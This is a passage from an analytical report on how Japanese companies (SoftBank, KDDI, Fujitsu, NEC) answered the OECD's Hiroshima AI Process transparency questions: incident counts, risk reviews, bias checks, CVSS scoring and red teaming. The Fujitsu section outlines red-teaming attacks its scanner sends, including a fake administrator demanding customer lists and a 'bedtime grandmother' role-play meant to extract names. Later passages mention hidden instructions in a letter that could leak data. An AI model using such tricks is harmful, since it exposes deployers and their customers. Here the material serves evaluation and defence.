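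A second set of slides, Wataoka's (2025) *LLM開発段階における安全性‧セキュリティ対策*, for Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, covers everything from training data to the finished service. Wataoka explained that SB Intuitions blocks illegal websites and masks personal information in the data. After red teaming and safety training, the company adds fixed instructions and guardrails when the model is in use. He named six benchmarks, two of them internal, but gave no scores for Sarashina.

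SB Intuitions published scores for a guardrail in March 2026. In *WildGuardTestJP*, Kavumba, Bertolissi and colleagues translated an English safety benchmark into Japanese and tested their own guardrail on it. It scored 88.2 out of 100 on users' prompts and 78.3 on models' answers, close to the best systems in the comparison, on a measure that penalises both missed harm and false alarms. It scored 83.5 on prompts written to evade detection and 92.3 on ordinary ones. These scores measure how well the guardrail recognises harmful text, not how often Sarashina produces it.

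More may follow from joint research that NICT, a state research institute for information and communications technology, has announced with SB Intuitions (NICT 2026). The research covers building data, evaluating models and making them safe.

### "We have not had any incidents so far"

The OECD asked whether the company documents the steps it takes after reported incidents. SoftBank replied, "We have not had any incidents so far", and said it would handle any incident under a procedure it had already defined. When asked about public reporting, it said it had no record of sharing or publishing incident information because there had been no incidents. If a "significant" one occurred, it planned to inform the public promptly through press releases and other announcements, and to notify customers as needed.

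SoftBank does not define "incident" or "significant" in these answers. It has criteria for assessing an incident's impact and says it shares them with internal staff and with executives inside and outside the company, but it does not publish them.

Suppose the invented clinic chatbot leaves chest pain out of a summary and the doctor notices in time. Under a definition that includes near misses, this is an incident. A company that counts only actual injuries, or only cases that reach its central response team, could record it as an ordinary error. If the threshold is high enough, "no incidents" is easy to believe but means little. A claim that no SoftBank AI service had ever given a customer a harmful answer would be remarkable, and the company would need very thorough monitoring to know it was true.

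SoftBank promises to announce significant incidents, so presumably it also recognises lesser ones, and its statement that no incident had occurred covers both. It does not say when it began counting, or whether it counted incidents at SB Intuitions or with AI tools that its employees use internally. The unsafe answers in Wataoka's slides do not contradict the statement, since they came from testing and the slides are from after April 2025.

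Outsiders have few ways to check SoftBank's statement that no incident had occurred. They can search press releases, news reports, court cases and public databases of AI incidents. A clear case from before 16 April 2025 would be evidence against the statement, but finding none would not confirm it, because companies can resolve problems privately with customers. A lack of press releases is also weak evidence, because SoftBank promises them only for incidents it considers significant.

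SoftBank could learn of an incident from outsiders, who can report weaknesses to its computer security response team, or from security firms and industry groups. It says it has no reward programme for such reports. These channels suit security flaws better than errors such as a wrong medical summary, which a patient or doctor might never think to report to a security team.

Even so, SoftBank's statement that no incident had occurred is more specific than a description of its incident process, which could be accurate however many incidents the company had had. One well-documented incident could disprove the statement. Readers can also compare it with later reports. NTT provided no such baseline because it left the question about public reporting unanswered.

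SoftBank has since described on its website what it would do after a "significant ethical or social incident". The president would lead an emergency headquarters, which would report to government ministries when necessary. The company gives no threshold there either, and it does not repeat or update its statement that it has had no incidents.

### No second report by the end of November 2026

A second-round report would have been the natural place for an update, but on 30 November 2026 the OECD still listed none from SoftBank, despite the company's pledge. Neither the OECD's list nor SoftBank's governance page gives a reason, and the governance page still says that the company takes part in the reporting framework. SoftBank may have decided not to file, or it may be late.

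SoftBank (2026) announced in April that it would start selling services based on Sarashina to businesses and local governments from June, using its own data centres. Its statement that no incident had occurred dates from more than a year before that launch, so it does not show how those services have performed.

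## KDDI: planning-stage checklists and a model-building subsidiary

KDDI, which competes with SoftBank in mobile telephony, also relies on a subsidiary to build language models. Unlike SoftBank, it names the subsidiary, ELYZA, in its answers to the OECD. KDDI (2025) explains how staff review an AI project at the planning stage but gives much less detail about testing the finished system. Nearly everything it says about ELYZA concerns training data.

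### Risk classes without names

KDDI classifies risks by use, so it would classify the risks of a language model that drafts internal memos separately from those of the same model answering customers. The starting point is nine principles that KDDI adopted on 30 August 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT appeared. They apply to the whole group, whether a company develops AI, uses it or supplies data for it.

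KDDI's principles are softly worded. On fairness, developers and users should "pay attention to the possibility of bias". People should be able to overrule an AI system's decision "if necessary and possible". The safety principle covers harm to life, body or property "through actuators or other devices", wording that fits physical harm from a drone better than harm from a chatbot's bad advice.

KDDI also takes account of three outside documents. The first is the EU's AI Act, which NTT and SoftBank also refer to. The second is the AI Risk Management Framework from the US standards agency NIST, which is voluntary and describes how to find, measure and manage risks but doesn't sort AI uses into risk levels. The third is Japan's AI Guidelines for Business, which are also voluntary and give separate advice to developers, providers and users. The version of KDDI's report on the OECD's website still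 credits the Japanese guidelines to the communications and education ministries, but they came from the communications ministry and the economy and industry ministry.

The company does not explain how it combines these documents. NTT names three risk levels and SoftBank four, but KDDI names none, so readers cannot tell whether it prohibits any use. It says only that its internal rules contain numerical and descriptive criteria and that it assesses systems according to their "significance". For details it links to a page on company-wide risk management. Like NTT's examples of risk, the definition on that page starts from harm to the company, covering anything that may affect "the achievement of our management objectives".

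### A checklist, interviews and an advisory board

The checklist gives concrete examples of AI risks, and staff use it to decide whether each risk is present in a planned system. KDDI calls this a "by design" approach. Its advantage is that a team can more easily change its data or drop a feature before it has built anything. The OECD asked about risks over the whole life of a system, but KDDI's answer covers the planning phase. KDDI also cites the checklist when the OECD asks what steps it takes against those risks.

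Asked how it tests a system before release, KDDI replied that internal auditors use the completed checklist to conduct interviews and judge whether the system is appropriate. When necessary, it also consults an advisory board of outside experts.

KDDI's use of internal auditors may make its review more independent than NTT's, in which the project's own manager is one of the two assessors. Internal auditors normally work outside the team they examine, so they have less reason than a project manager to approve a weak plan. The advisory board could add another check, but it advises on the appropriate use of data, including AI, and meets only as needed. KDDI mentions the board in three answers but gives no example of a case it considered or advice it gave.

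Neither the interviews nor the board meetings are tests in the OECD's sense, because nobody has to run the system.

### Reviewing documents and testing behaviour

Suppose KDDI were planning a chatbot that answers mobile customers' questions about their bills and can change their contracts. An auditor who reads the checklist and interviews the team might learn that the team plans to train the chatbot on recorded customer calls without the customers' consent. The auditor might also find that no employee is responsible for handling complaints about wrong answers. Testing the finished chatbot might not reveal either problem.

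They would discover other things, for example that the chatbot might invent a cancellation fee for customers with old contracts, give a subscriber's address to someone claiming to be her husband, or switch a customer to a new plan when he had only asked what switching would cost. The team could have completed the checklist honestly without knowing about these faults. In an interview, its members would truthfully say that they had instructed the chatbot to protect personal data.

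This matters more for language models than for conventional software. Programmers write the rules that a billing program follows, so an auditor can learn a good deal from its specification. A language model learns most of its behaviour from training data, so its developers' intentions are a poor guide to how it will respond to an unusual request.

Tests can miss faults too, especially rare ones. If the chatbot reveals an address in one in 1,000 conversations, a trial of 100 conversations has about a 90% chance of missing the fault (0.999^100 ≈ 0.90). The testers would need about 3,000 conversations for a 95% chance of seeing it. Red teaming improves the odds because the testers look for weak points instead of waiting for one to appear. A good review can help them by identifying where a failure would do the most harm.

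KDDI's other answers suggest that it does test its systems. For each item on the checklist, the company gives examples of test methods. An item about leaks of personal data, for instance, might come with instructions for trying to extract another customer's address. KDDI also runs tests in an environment isolated from its commercial services, both before launch and whenever necessary. In the invented case, a failed test would therefore not change a real customer's contract.

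These measures are useful, and the list of methods could connect the two kinds of assessment. But KDDI does not say whether teams must use the methods or whether the auditors see the results. It also does not make clear when the interviews take place. If they happen during planning, there is no finished system to test, so the auditors' approval cannot depend on how it behaves. If they happen later, the auditors could ask for test results. KDDI does not name any test it has run or any result that would delay a launch, and the work in the isolated environment could be mostly ordinary security and reliability checks.

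Japan's AI Safety Institute (Japan AISI) mentions concerns about misuse and inaccurate output in its guide to red teaming. A document review is poorly suited to measuring either. The institute also made testing easier in September 2025 by releasing free, open-source software for safety evaluations that puts its guides on evaluation and red teaming into practice (Japan AISI, 2026). The software came out too late for KDDI's first report but well before its second.

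### ELYZA's data and ELYZA's models

ELYZA was a Japanese start-up before it joined the KDDI group. In its answer on investment, KDDI links to a March 2024 newspaper article about its plan to take control of ELYZA.

ELYZA appears by name in only two answers. In the one on data quality and bias, KDDI describes three measures:

- ELYZA automatically excludes offensive, discriminatory and sexual content from its data.
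- People remove further harmful content by hand, following a list of hazards from MLCommons, an industry group that develops AI benchmarks.
- Guidelines are meant to make the models' answers sensitive to gender and minorities.

KDDI introduces these as "objectives" on which ELYZA is focused, so some of them may be aims that ELYZA has not fully achieved.

The second answer is about copyright. ELYZA signs licensing agreements and takes legal measures if infringement occurs. It also respects robots.txt, a file that lists the pages a website's owner does not want automated programs to collect, and does not use data from sites that do not permit crawling. The crawling claim is one of the few in the report that an outsider could partly check, because a site's owner can look for ELYZA's crawler in the server logs, provided the crawler identifies itself.

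When ELYZA builds on another company's model, it can filter the data it adds, but the other company has already chosen the original training data. KDDI does not discuss this limit. According to *Japan's Digital Agency Selects 7 Domestic LLMs for Government AI Platform*, the agency chose a joint entry from KDDI and ELYZA for government trials in March 2026. The model's name, Llama-3.1-ELYZA-JP-70B, indicates that ELYZA started from Llama 3.1, a model by the US company Meta. KDDI does not mention Llama in its report or say which of ELYZA's models the two answers cover.

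A model trained on carefully filtered data can still state falsehoods or help a user who disguises a harmful request, so its developer has to test it. KDDI describes no red teaming or other safety tests of ELYZA's models, whereas SoftBank describes its red teaming of language models.

ELYZA may do such testing anyway. KDDI answered the testing question as a company that puts AI systems into service, and may not have considered its subsidiary. The group's principles apply to ELYZA, but KDDI does not say whether its checklist, auditors and isolated test environment do. In its answer on protecting model weights, KDDI says it classifies its information assets by importance, protects them accordingly and holds a certificate under ISO/IEC 27001, an international standard for information security. It does not mention weights or ELYZA.

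KDDI also supplies models that neither it nor its subsidiary built. With Amazon Web Services Japan, it helps businesses and local governments use open-source models and models from start-ups. The planning checklist may be most useful for this work, because KDDI has little influence over how these models were trained but can decide what customers use them for.

### Terms of use instead of test results

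KDDI answers the question about public documentation by describing its terms of use. It gives the terms for its advanced AI systems to users without publishing them, and posts the terms for services open to the public on its website. Terms of use can list what customers are forbidden to do, but they don't replace a model card or a test report. KDDI says only this about the sources of training data: it provides data when necessary and leaves out trade secrets and private information.

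For provenance marking, a research subsidiary is working on watermarks for images and ways to detect machine-translated text, but KDDI acknowledged that it had not put any of this into operation.

When asked how users know that they are dealing with an AI system, KDDI cited its principle of accountability, which it says includes disclosing the use of AI. The principle is a single sentence under which developers and users should "make efforts to fulfill their accountability to stakeholders". It does not mention disclosure, and KDDI describes no label or notice.

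### AI incidents in a security system

KDDI says it uses incident reports to identify risks and that anyone can report a weakness or an incident through its general contact form. It has no reward programme. KDDI answered each part of the OECD's combined question separately, so its report is clearer than many on this point.

An ordinary customer can find a general contact form more easily than a specialist security address. But the employee who reads the message has to recognise that the invented cancellation fee came from an AI system and pass the complaint to somebody who can correct it, a step KDDI does not describe.

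Employees report security incidents, vulnerabilities and suspicious activity through a separate internal system. KDDI's *Security Portal* explains that the departments concerned meet to decide on countermeasures and, if necessary, hold a "Major Incident Response Meeting" and inform management. It gives an information leak as an example. This system would suit a case in which a chatbot reveals an address, but it might not suit one in which a chatbot quotes a false fee, because that involves neither an attack nor a data leak.

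KDDI shares information about weaknesses and incidents with public institutions and industry associations in the same way whether or not an advanced AI system is involved. Using established channels is sensible because people already know and staff them, but AI incidents may be overlooked among the others. KDDI does not directly answer the OECD's question about public reporting, and it describes no separate public reporting of AI incidents. It refers instead to its annual cybersecurity report. The latest edition, KDDI's *Cybersecurity Annual Report* (2026), covers security policies, governance, research and the company's security business.

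KDDI also gives no count of incidents. When asked whether it documents the steps it takes after an incident, KDDI replied that it has a risk management system for this, but it did not explain what staff record.

### Advice from a law professor

In March 2025, a month before the report came out, eight KDDI employees met Kei Narihira, an associate professor of law at Kyushu University, to discuss AI and human rights. KDDI's *Stakeholder Dialogue in FY2024* summarises the advice. Narihira told the company that it should:

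- share information about incidents and countermeasures with business customers, because different AI systems may interact across networks in unpredictable ways;
- use workshops and similar methods to give employees a sense of responsibility;
- pass on risks and incidents from running services to the departments that plan and design them;
- disclose its work internationally through the OECD's reporting framework, and also in a form that people in Japan can easily understand.

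KDDI had already announced in February that it would take part, so the meeting cannot have prompted that decision. The third recommendation is the most relevant to the report. A checklist used in planning improves only if the people who write it hear what went wrong in earlier services. KDDI answered "yes" on incident reports, which implies some feedback of this kind, but it does not describe how an incident leads to a new item on the checklist. In its published response, the company "reaffirmed the importance" of recognising unpredictable risks and sharing countermeasures, but did not commit to a particular change.

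### The second report

KDDI filed its second report under Version 2.0, which has separate tick boxes for practices that its first report grouped together. Interviews by auditors fit best under the box for qualitative assessments such as expert judgement, not under either red-teaming box. The form also has a table for the practices used at each stage of a system's life, from planning to operation, and the 2025 checklist would fill only the planning row.

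A difference between KDDI's two reports may not reflect a change in practice. KDDI ticked internal red teaming in 2026 but not in 2025. It could have started the practice in between, or it could have already been doing it and left it out of the first report. The tick could also refer to ordinary security work, because a footnote in Version 2.0 defines red teaming as imitating an adversary's attack on "an enterprise's security posture". A telecommunications company could meet that definition by testing its networks, without testing how a language model responds to attacks.

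## Fujitsu: answers built on its own testing tools

Fujitsu answered the OECD's question about testing by describing its own software, whereas KDDI described interviews. Fujitsu sells programs for finding faults in AI systems, and its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), one of the longest from Japan, names them repeatedly.

Fujitsu's answers tend not to distinguish between three claims: that it has a testing tool, that it uses the tool on its own AI systems, and that a system passed the test. Fujitsu shows that the tools exist and gives some evidence that it uses them, but it reports no test result for any model.

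### Mapping risks from past incidents

When the OECD asked how it classifies risks, Fujitsu named its "AI Ethics Risk Comprehension" technology, which follows the EU's ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI. Unlike NTT and SoftBank, Fujitsu lists no risk levels. It says it concentrates on "ethical biases and vulnerability risks", which leaves out much of the G7's list of risks, such as help with biological weapons.

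Fujitsu's *Promoting Trustworthy AI* (2023) explains the method. Ethics checklists are general, so the person assessing a project must work out what each item means for that project. Fujitsu's researchers collected news articles about AI incidents and linked thousands of passages to 150 checklist items. If the project is a system that screens loan applications and the item is about whether the data represent a diverse range of people, the tool suggests checking for a bias towards lending to men. It then traces how such a bias could pass from the developers to the model and on to the loan officer who makes the decision.

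Fujitsu applied the method to a job-matching website that a group company runs for Iwate prefecture, and found 150 events that might be unethical, each with an explanation of how it could happen. Fujitsu's own ethics assessment team also used the tool and cut the time for an assessment from several days to two hours. This is evidence of use inside the company, although it dates from two years before the OECD report. Fujitsu does not say whether the two-hour assessments found as many problems as the slower ones. A method that relies on past incidents is also likely to miss kinds of harm that nobody has reported.

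### How the scanner and guardrail work

Fujitsu's LLM Vulnerability Scanner automates red teaming. Fujitsu (2024) announced it that December, together with a guardrail, and four of its researchers explained both in Fujitsu's *Next-generation security through AI agent collaboration* (2025). A scan goes roughly like this:

1. The user chooses a language model, which can be a well-known one such as GPT-4o or the company's own.
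2. The scanner sends it attacks. Some are obvious, such as a message from a supposed administrator who wants the customer list. Others look harmless. In one, the user asks the model to act like a grandmother who reads out British names at bedtime. The names themselves do no damage, but a similar trick might extract confidential ones.
3. The scanner selects further attacks according to the model's replies.
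4. A dashboard shows what share of the attacks succeeded and how severe they were.
5. The software turns the weaknesses it found into rules for the guardrail, which blocks malicious requests once the model is in service.

In its answer on testing, Fujitsu says the scanner covers more than 7,700 vulnerabilities. Fujitsu's product page, *LLM Vulnerability Scanner and Guardrails*, gives the same figure, but the December 2024 press release linked in the answer gives "over 3,500". Fujitsu may have expanded the scanner in the four months between the press release and the answer. By March 2026 the number was over 9,000, according to Fujitsu's *Why AI Security is the New C-Suite Mandate* (2026).

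In July 2025 one of the researchers described the scanner's coverage as "over 7,000 malicious prompts and 25 attack types". The 7,700 vulnerabilities may therefore be mostly test prompts, about 300 for each type of attack, rather than separate flaws. Having many versions is useful because a model may refuse a request in one wording and accept it in another. But the number only shows how much the scanner tests, not how well a model resists the attacks. Fujitsu could have given the OECD the same answer whether 77 of the 7,700 attacks succeeded (1%) or 770 did (10%).

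Fujitsu also presents the guardrail as a test, although it is mainly a defence. In the researchers' example, a user asks, "for research purposes", about the main components of the explosive TNT, and the guardrail blocks the question. It would presumably also block a chemistry student, who could find the answer in an encyclopedia. XSTest, one of the benchmarks SoftBank cites, measures this kind of excessive caution. Fujitsu does not report how often its guardrail blocks harmless requests.

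Because the guardrail's rules come from the scan, a second scan with the same attacks would probably produce good results even if new attacks still got through. A more convincing test would use attacks that weren't used to write the rules. The scanner can adapt its attacks, which may help, but Fujitsu publishes no comparison of a model with and without the guardrail.

Fujitsu reported that its ethics technologies are in the OECD's catalogue of tools for trustworthy AI. The catalogue also has an entry for the scanner and guardrail, *LLM Vulnerability scanner and guardrails*, but the entry gives no examples of use, and the OECD does not vet the tools it lists.

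### A fairness tool for tables of data

The fourth tool, Fujitsu AI Ethics for Fairness, runs in a web browser. A developer uploads data, checks it for differences in treatment between groups of people, reduces those differences and compares the resulting models. Fujitsu aims it at companies whose systems screen borrowers or job applicants.

Its special feature is finding bias against combinations of groups. Suppose a bank receives 100 applications each from younger men, older men, younger women and older women, and approves 60, 40, 40 and 60 of them, respectively. Men and women have the same approval rate, 50%, and so do younger and older people, so checking sex alone or age alone would find no bias. But the bank approves only 40% of older men and younger women.

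Fujitsu warns in the terms of use that the results may not accurately capture or reduce social discrimination. The tool works on data in tables, so it suits a loan model much better than a chatbot that might write insulting text about a minority. Fujitsu's *Free access to APIs and web applications of our technology* lists another product for language models, LLM Bias Diagnosis, but Fujitsu did not name it in its answer to the OECD about harmful bias.

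### Having a tool, using it and reporting a result

Fujitsu begins its answer on testing by saying that it "aims to provide a safe and reliable AI system". The rest mostly describes what the scanner and guardrail can do. Read strictly, the answer commits Fujitsu to an aim and establishes that the two tools exist.

Fujitsu goes further in its answer on how it identifies risks. It says it "implements" several practices, including the scanner, which it describes as monitoring risks before and after deployment. Fujitsu is thus claiming to use the scanner, though it does not say which models it scans or how often. The practice may also have been new, since Fujitsu had planned to start offering customers a trial of the full set of security technologies only in March 2025, a month before it filed.

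The claim is weaker for the fairness tool. In two answers, Fujitsu says it recommends the tool to projects. In a third, it describes a dedicated space where customers can check their own data, although the OECD had asked about Fujitsu's own testing in secure environments.

| Tool | Evidence that Fujitsu uses it | Published result |
|---|---|---|
| Risk comprehension method | Applied to the Iwate job site; used by the in-house assessment team | 150 possible problems listed for the site, but no test of how the site behaves |
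| Scanner | A general statement, with no model named | None |
| Guardrail | A general statement, with no model named | None |
| Fairness tool | Recommended to projects and offered to customers | None |

Fujitsu's answers to the OECD do not mention Takane, the obvious model to name. Fujitsu put this language model on sale on 30 September 2024, almost seven months before the OECD report, for use in fields such as finance and government (Fujitsu, 2024). Fujitsu built it on Command R+, a model from the Canadian company Cohere, and gave it further training in Japanese.

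Fujitsu does publish test results on Takane's command of Japanese. At the launch, it reported an average score of 0.92 on JGLUE, a benchmark of Japanese language understanding, against 0.84 for Command R+ and 0.88 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. The launch announcement has no safety scores. Fujitsu planned field trials of the scanner and guardrail with Cohere from December 2024, so it may well have scanned Takane since the launch, but it does not say so in the report.

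Publishing a full scan could show attackers which prompts work. That is a good reason to keep those prompts secret, but a weaker reason to withhold the overall success rate, or even the fact that a scan took place.

### Two checks within quality assurance

Fujitsu treats the risks of AI as a matter of product quality. A global guideline covers everything the group sells, and employees must write more specific rules to suit each country, product and customer. Within this system there are two procedures for AI:

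- The AI Ethics Check helps to decide whether a piece of business should go ahead on ethical grounds.
- The AI Risk Assessment looks for problems of quality, security and ethics early in a project. Assessors refer to international standards and to ALTAI, the EU expert group's checklist for trustworthy AI.

Fujitsu also says it reviews "all AI Business Negotiation", which presumably means every prospective AI deal. The company can still turn down the contract at that stage.

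Fujitsu instructs project teams to settle who holds intellectual property rights and who is responsible for personal data, and to analyse whether an attacker could extract training data. For fairness, it only recommends its tool. A team might use another method, but the answers include no requirement to run a fairness test. Fujitsu also does not say that a project needs a scan before release, or what attack success rate would stop a project.

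The ethics check and the risk assessment were also limited geographically. Fujitsu says it introduced them "in Japan", although it has customers in more than 100 countries. The review of "all" deals either covered only deals in Japan or was a separate, wider procedure.

### Incidents, weaknesses and unanswered questions

Fujitsu requires employees to report risks and incidents. Outside security researchers can report weaknesses in its products, and anyone can use an inquiry form. After a security incident, Fujitsu says it investigates the cause, determines the extent of the damage, restores the system and takes steps to prevent a repeat. The chief quality officer oversees efforts to prevent serious incidents from recurring, and the company's procedure for escalating problems takes account of AI.

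Fujitsu is more direct about disclosure than NTT or KDDI. It reports to government authorities "as necessary", publishes weaknesses in its products under an established policy, and posts information about its incident response on its website. These channels serve its whole IT business, so, like KDDI's, they may miss a false answer from a language model. Fujitsu does not describe any AI incidents or say how many it has had, whereas SoftBank said it had had none.

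Several parts of the OECD's questions have no answer:

- **Reward programme:** Fujitsu does not say whether it pays outsiders or offers them any other incentive to report weaknesses, though it may still have a programme.
- **Risk metrics:** the same question begins by asking whether the company uses metrics. Fujitsu skips this too, although its scanner produces two, the success rate and the severity of attacks.
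- **Incident records:** Fujitsu explains who handles serious incidents but not what staff write down or keep.
- **Model weights:** it classifies, encrypts and restricts access to confidential information in general, without mentioning weights.

When asked what it publishes about its systems, Fujitsu listed what it tells customers when they negotiate a contract.

Fujitsu answered the question on provenance marking with "Currently, Fujitsu is not using these." It then described a government-backed project to detect and analyse disinformation, which may help people recognise fakes made by others but does not label what Fujitsu's own systems produce.

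### Changes since April 2025

Fujitsu filed its second report in the third quarter of 2026, under Version 2.0. A company that ticks internal red teaming on that form is claiming to use it, whereas Fujitsu's 2025 answer on testing contained no claim of use. The tick does not show what the red teaming found.

On its website, Fujitsu now describes stricter rules than it reported to the OECD in 2025. Every AI business must pass the ethics check, and Fujitsu rejects any whose risks cannot be reduced. Each region carries out its own check under an "AI Ethics Leader", so the procedure now extends beyond Japan. Risk assessments cover all projects to develop or deliver AI. Fujitsu also says it abandons any system that the EU's AI Act would prohibit, retests models after updates and clearly identifies AI-generated content, though it does not explain how.

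Fujitsu does not date these rules, so some may be older than its first report. The regional checks are the most likely to be new, because the 2025 answer mentions only Japan. The power to reject a project may be just a clearer description of the earlier check, which Fujitsu already used to decide whether business should go ahead. Fujitsu does not say how many projects it has rejected.

Fujitsu also sells the scanner and guardrail in a package with customised AI models, hardware and support. In its March 2026 article, Fujitsu advises other companies to measure their AI security with bias scores, "Vulnerability Indices" and the average time they take to detect and respond to a problem. It gives none of these figures for its own systems in the article or on its governance page.

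## NEC: security testing and information kept for customers

NEC competes with Fujitsu for many of the same business and government customers, but its answers to the OECD contain far less about particular tools than Fujitsu's do. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), NEC describes testing mainly in terms of computer security. It gives most information about its AI systems to customers and little to the public.

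### From data flows to the company's risk list

NEC looks for risks by tracing data through the life of an AI system and the business process the system serves. For example, NEC might build an assistant that drafts replies to an insurer's claim letters. The letters would go into a document store, a language model would draft the replies, an employee would check them, and a log would keep a copy of everything. At each step, assessors could ask who can see the data and what would happen if it leaked. NEC adds the results to its company-wide list of risks "where and when necessary".

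This method is well suited to finding privacy risks, because a map of the data shows where a claimant's medical details could leak. It is less suited to finding false statements that a model produces from accurate letters. NEC does not name any risk levels or explain how serious a risk must be to be added to the company-wide list.

NEC's chief risk officer, other senior executives and AI experts from several divisions help identify risks. *AI Governance*, a page on NEC's website, says the chief digital officer leads AI governance under a risk and compliance committee, which the board oversees. It also says the divisions that handle products work with a "second line" of staff responsible for areas such as law, human rights, privacy, quality and security. NEC says its risk assessments also consider whether consumers accept a use of AI, which a map of data flows would not reveal.

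### Testing before shipment

NEC's answer on testing lists its security checks under the heading "Red teaming". Developers scan their own systems for known weaknesses, and internal security teams carry out penetration tests, in which specialists attack a system as an intruder would. These checks are "required/recommended", depending on the system's security level, but NEC does not say at which level they become required. It runs penetration tests when it sets up an environment and afterwards only when necessary, so a later change to the model might not lead to a new test.

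NEC uses "red teaming" in the security sense that Version 2.0 later adopted, rather than for attacks on a language model's answers like those at SB Intuitions. Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications notes in its guide's glossary that penetration testing can develop into testing for threats specific to AI models, such as poisoned training data. NEC does not say whether its tests cover such threats.

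NEC also reports external security assessments of its generative AI and quality assessments against internal criteria. The division that develops the model and the business divisions receive the external findings and discuss countermeasures. NEC does not publish the quality criteria, which may well cover false or harmful answers.

NEC describes its clearest test of a model's behaviour in its answer on bias. It has built a dataset for detecting bias and uses it to inspect AI "at the time of shipment". With partner companies, it has also introduced a system to check for harmful bias and guardrails that detect bias in a model's output. This is a firmer claim than that of Fujitsu, which only recommended its fairness tool to projects. But NEC does not give the size of the dataset, the groups of people it covers or the result that would stop a shipment. It also reports no bias statistics, although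 the ministry defines bias evaluation as measurement with statistics such as demographic parity, which compares how often different groups receive a favourable decision.

The dataset reappears in NEC's answers on research and on benefits to society. NEC gave the same six examples in answer to three questions, and three of them involve work on the dataset. The third question was about increasing the social, economic and environmental benefits of AI, but the examples are mostly about avoiding harm.

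### How CVSS works

NEC uses internal documents such as "Cyber Security Checklists" early in a project and the CVSS value in its evaluation before shipment. CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, is a public standard for rating the severity of software weaknesses from 0 to 10, maintained by FIRST, an international association of security response teams. The base score combines how easily an attacker could exploit a weakness with how much this would harm the secrecy of data, their integrity (whether someone can tamper with them) and the availability of the service.

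Suppose the insurer's assistant has a flaw in its web interface. Any employee with an ordinary account can change a number in the web address and read every claimant's letters. Under version 3.1 of CVSS, an assessor would choose these values:

| Question | Answer | Value |
|---|---|---|
| From where can someone attack? | Over a network | 0.85 |
| How complicated is the attack? | Simple | 0.77 |
| What access does the attacker need? | An ordinary account | 0.62 |
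| Does another person have to do something? | No | 0.85 |
| Loss of secrecy | High | 0.56 |
| Tampering with data | None | 0 |
| Loss of service | None | 0 |

If the damage stays within the system that has the flaw, the calculation is:

- Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0)] = 3.595
- Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835
- Score = 3.595 + 2.835 = 6.430, which CVSS rounds up to 6.5

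A score of 6.5 is in the "medium" band, which runs from 4.0 to 6.9. If the attacker needed no account, 0.62 would become 0.85 and the score would rise to 7.5, which is "high". A security team can use such scores to decide what to repair first. NEC does not say which version it uses (version 4.0, from 2023, calculates scores differently) or what score would delay a shipment.

### Why the score misses harmful and false answers

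Suppose the assistant has no security flaw and nobody attacks it, but it drafts a letter wrongly telling a claimant that her policy excludes water damage, and the employee signs it. No data have leaked, the stored policy is unchanged and the service is still running, so all three damage values are zero. Under the rules of CVSS, the score is then 0. An assistant that wrote colder letters to people with foreign names would also score 0.

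CVSS rates what an attacker could do by exploiting a weakness. No attacker is involved when the assistant writes a false letter, although an assessor might argue that the letter damages the integrity of information. CVSS also has no value for how often something goes wrong. A security team can usually reproduce a flaw like the one in the web address and confirm that a repair works. But the assistant might misstate a policy in one letter out of 500, and the insurer would need to know that rate to decide whether to use the assistant.

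CVSS can still be useful for some attacks on language models. If hidden instructions in one claimant's letter made the assistant reveal another claimant's medical details, an assessor could score the weakness much like the web flaw. NEC distinguishes "AI Security", which protects AI from outside threats, from "AI Safety", which prevents harm to people, property and the environment. CVSS falls under AI Security, while for AI Safety its report describes the bias dataset and the undisclosed quality criteria. NEC is also researching how to find hallucinations by checking a model's output against the original text. That might catch the false letter about water damage, but NEC describes it as research and not as a check before shipment.

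### What NEC means by independent testing

NEC explains that, for "independent external testing", a system "can undergo" a penetration test by an in-house team or by specialists from a group company, provided that the testers are separate from the project. A test can therefore count as independent and external even if no one outside the NEC group sees the system.

Using testers from outside the project team has some value, as with KDDI's internal auditors. A team within the group may also get access to source code and customer data that NEC could not easily show to outsiders. But the testers and the project team work for the same group, which earns money when the system ships. An outside firm also has a client to please, but it has other clients and its own reputation to protect.

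NEC also says that generative AI undergoes "externally conducted" security assessments. This may well mean assessments by outside companies, but NEC does not name any, and it has already used "external" for its own group's teams. "Can undergo" is also weaker than "undergoes", because it allows the test without requiring it. The answer is good evidence that NEC has testers from outside the project, but weak evidence that people outside the NEC group examine its models.

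### What customers learn and what the public learns

NEC's answers on transparency follow a consistent pattern:

| Subject | For customers | For the public |
|---|---|---|
| Results of risk evaluations | Reports and explanations from NEC | General information through industry groups, government committees and universities |
| Sources of training data | Information on request | Not normally disclosed |
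| Use of personal data and prompts | Policies shared in confidence with the parties concerned | Not disclosed |
| Incidents | Explanation of the problem, followed by improvements | "Not publicly shared" |
| AI and human rights principles | Leaflets prepared for each project | Full text on the website |

NEC is willing to give information about training data to "a customer or other party", so a researcher could ask for it. NEC keeps its detailed AI governance rules internal. Fujitsu also answered a question about publication by listing what it tells customers, and NTT gives test results for its retrieval systems only to customers. NEC keeps information for customers on more subjects than Fujitsu or NTT and says so more openly.

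NEC gives one reason in its answer on provenance marking. It sells mainly to other businesses, so it assumes that they learn in advance about AI-generated content. Other reasons are plausible. A customer's contract may forbid NEC to discuss the system, and an account of an incident could reveal who the customer is or how to repeat an attack. Many faults also depend on the customer's own documents and settings. A full private explanation helps the insurer more than a short public one when it checks the assistant against its own policies, demands a repair or refuses to pay.

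According to feedback from filers that the OECD published, other companies that sell to businesses also use their reports to inform clients and partners, typically because they want clear contracts and accountability for risk. A prospective customer can use NEC's report as a list of things to ask for before signing a contract.

But the people a system affects are often not NEC's customers. The woman with the water damage has no contract with NEC and may never learn that a language model drafted her letter. *生成AIを活用したシステムのリスクマネジメントについて* (2025), a set of slides by Masahiro Hayashitani of NEC, shows uses of technology that include identity checks for opening bank accounts, airport boarding and national identity schemes. A traveller or citizen would depend on the airport or government to pass on what NEC had told it, and either might prefer not to disclose a failure.

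If two insurers use the same model and one discovers the fault, NEC explains it to that insurer. NEC does not say that it also warns the other. Researchers cannot count incidents or see which kinds recur, and buyers cannot compare NEC's record with a competitor's before choosing between them.

NEC could publish the number of incidents in a year, and the results of the bias test on a model before any customer has adapted it, without identifying anyone. Confidentiality is a good reason to withhold a customer's name, documents and security arrangements, but a much weaker reason to withhold these results and incident numbers.

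### The more specific answers

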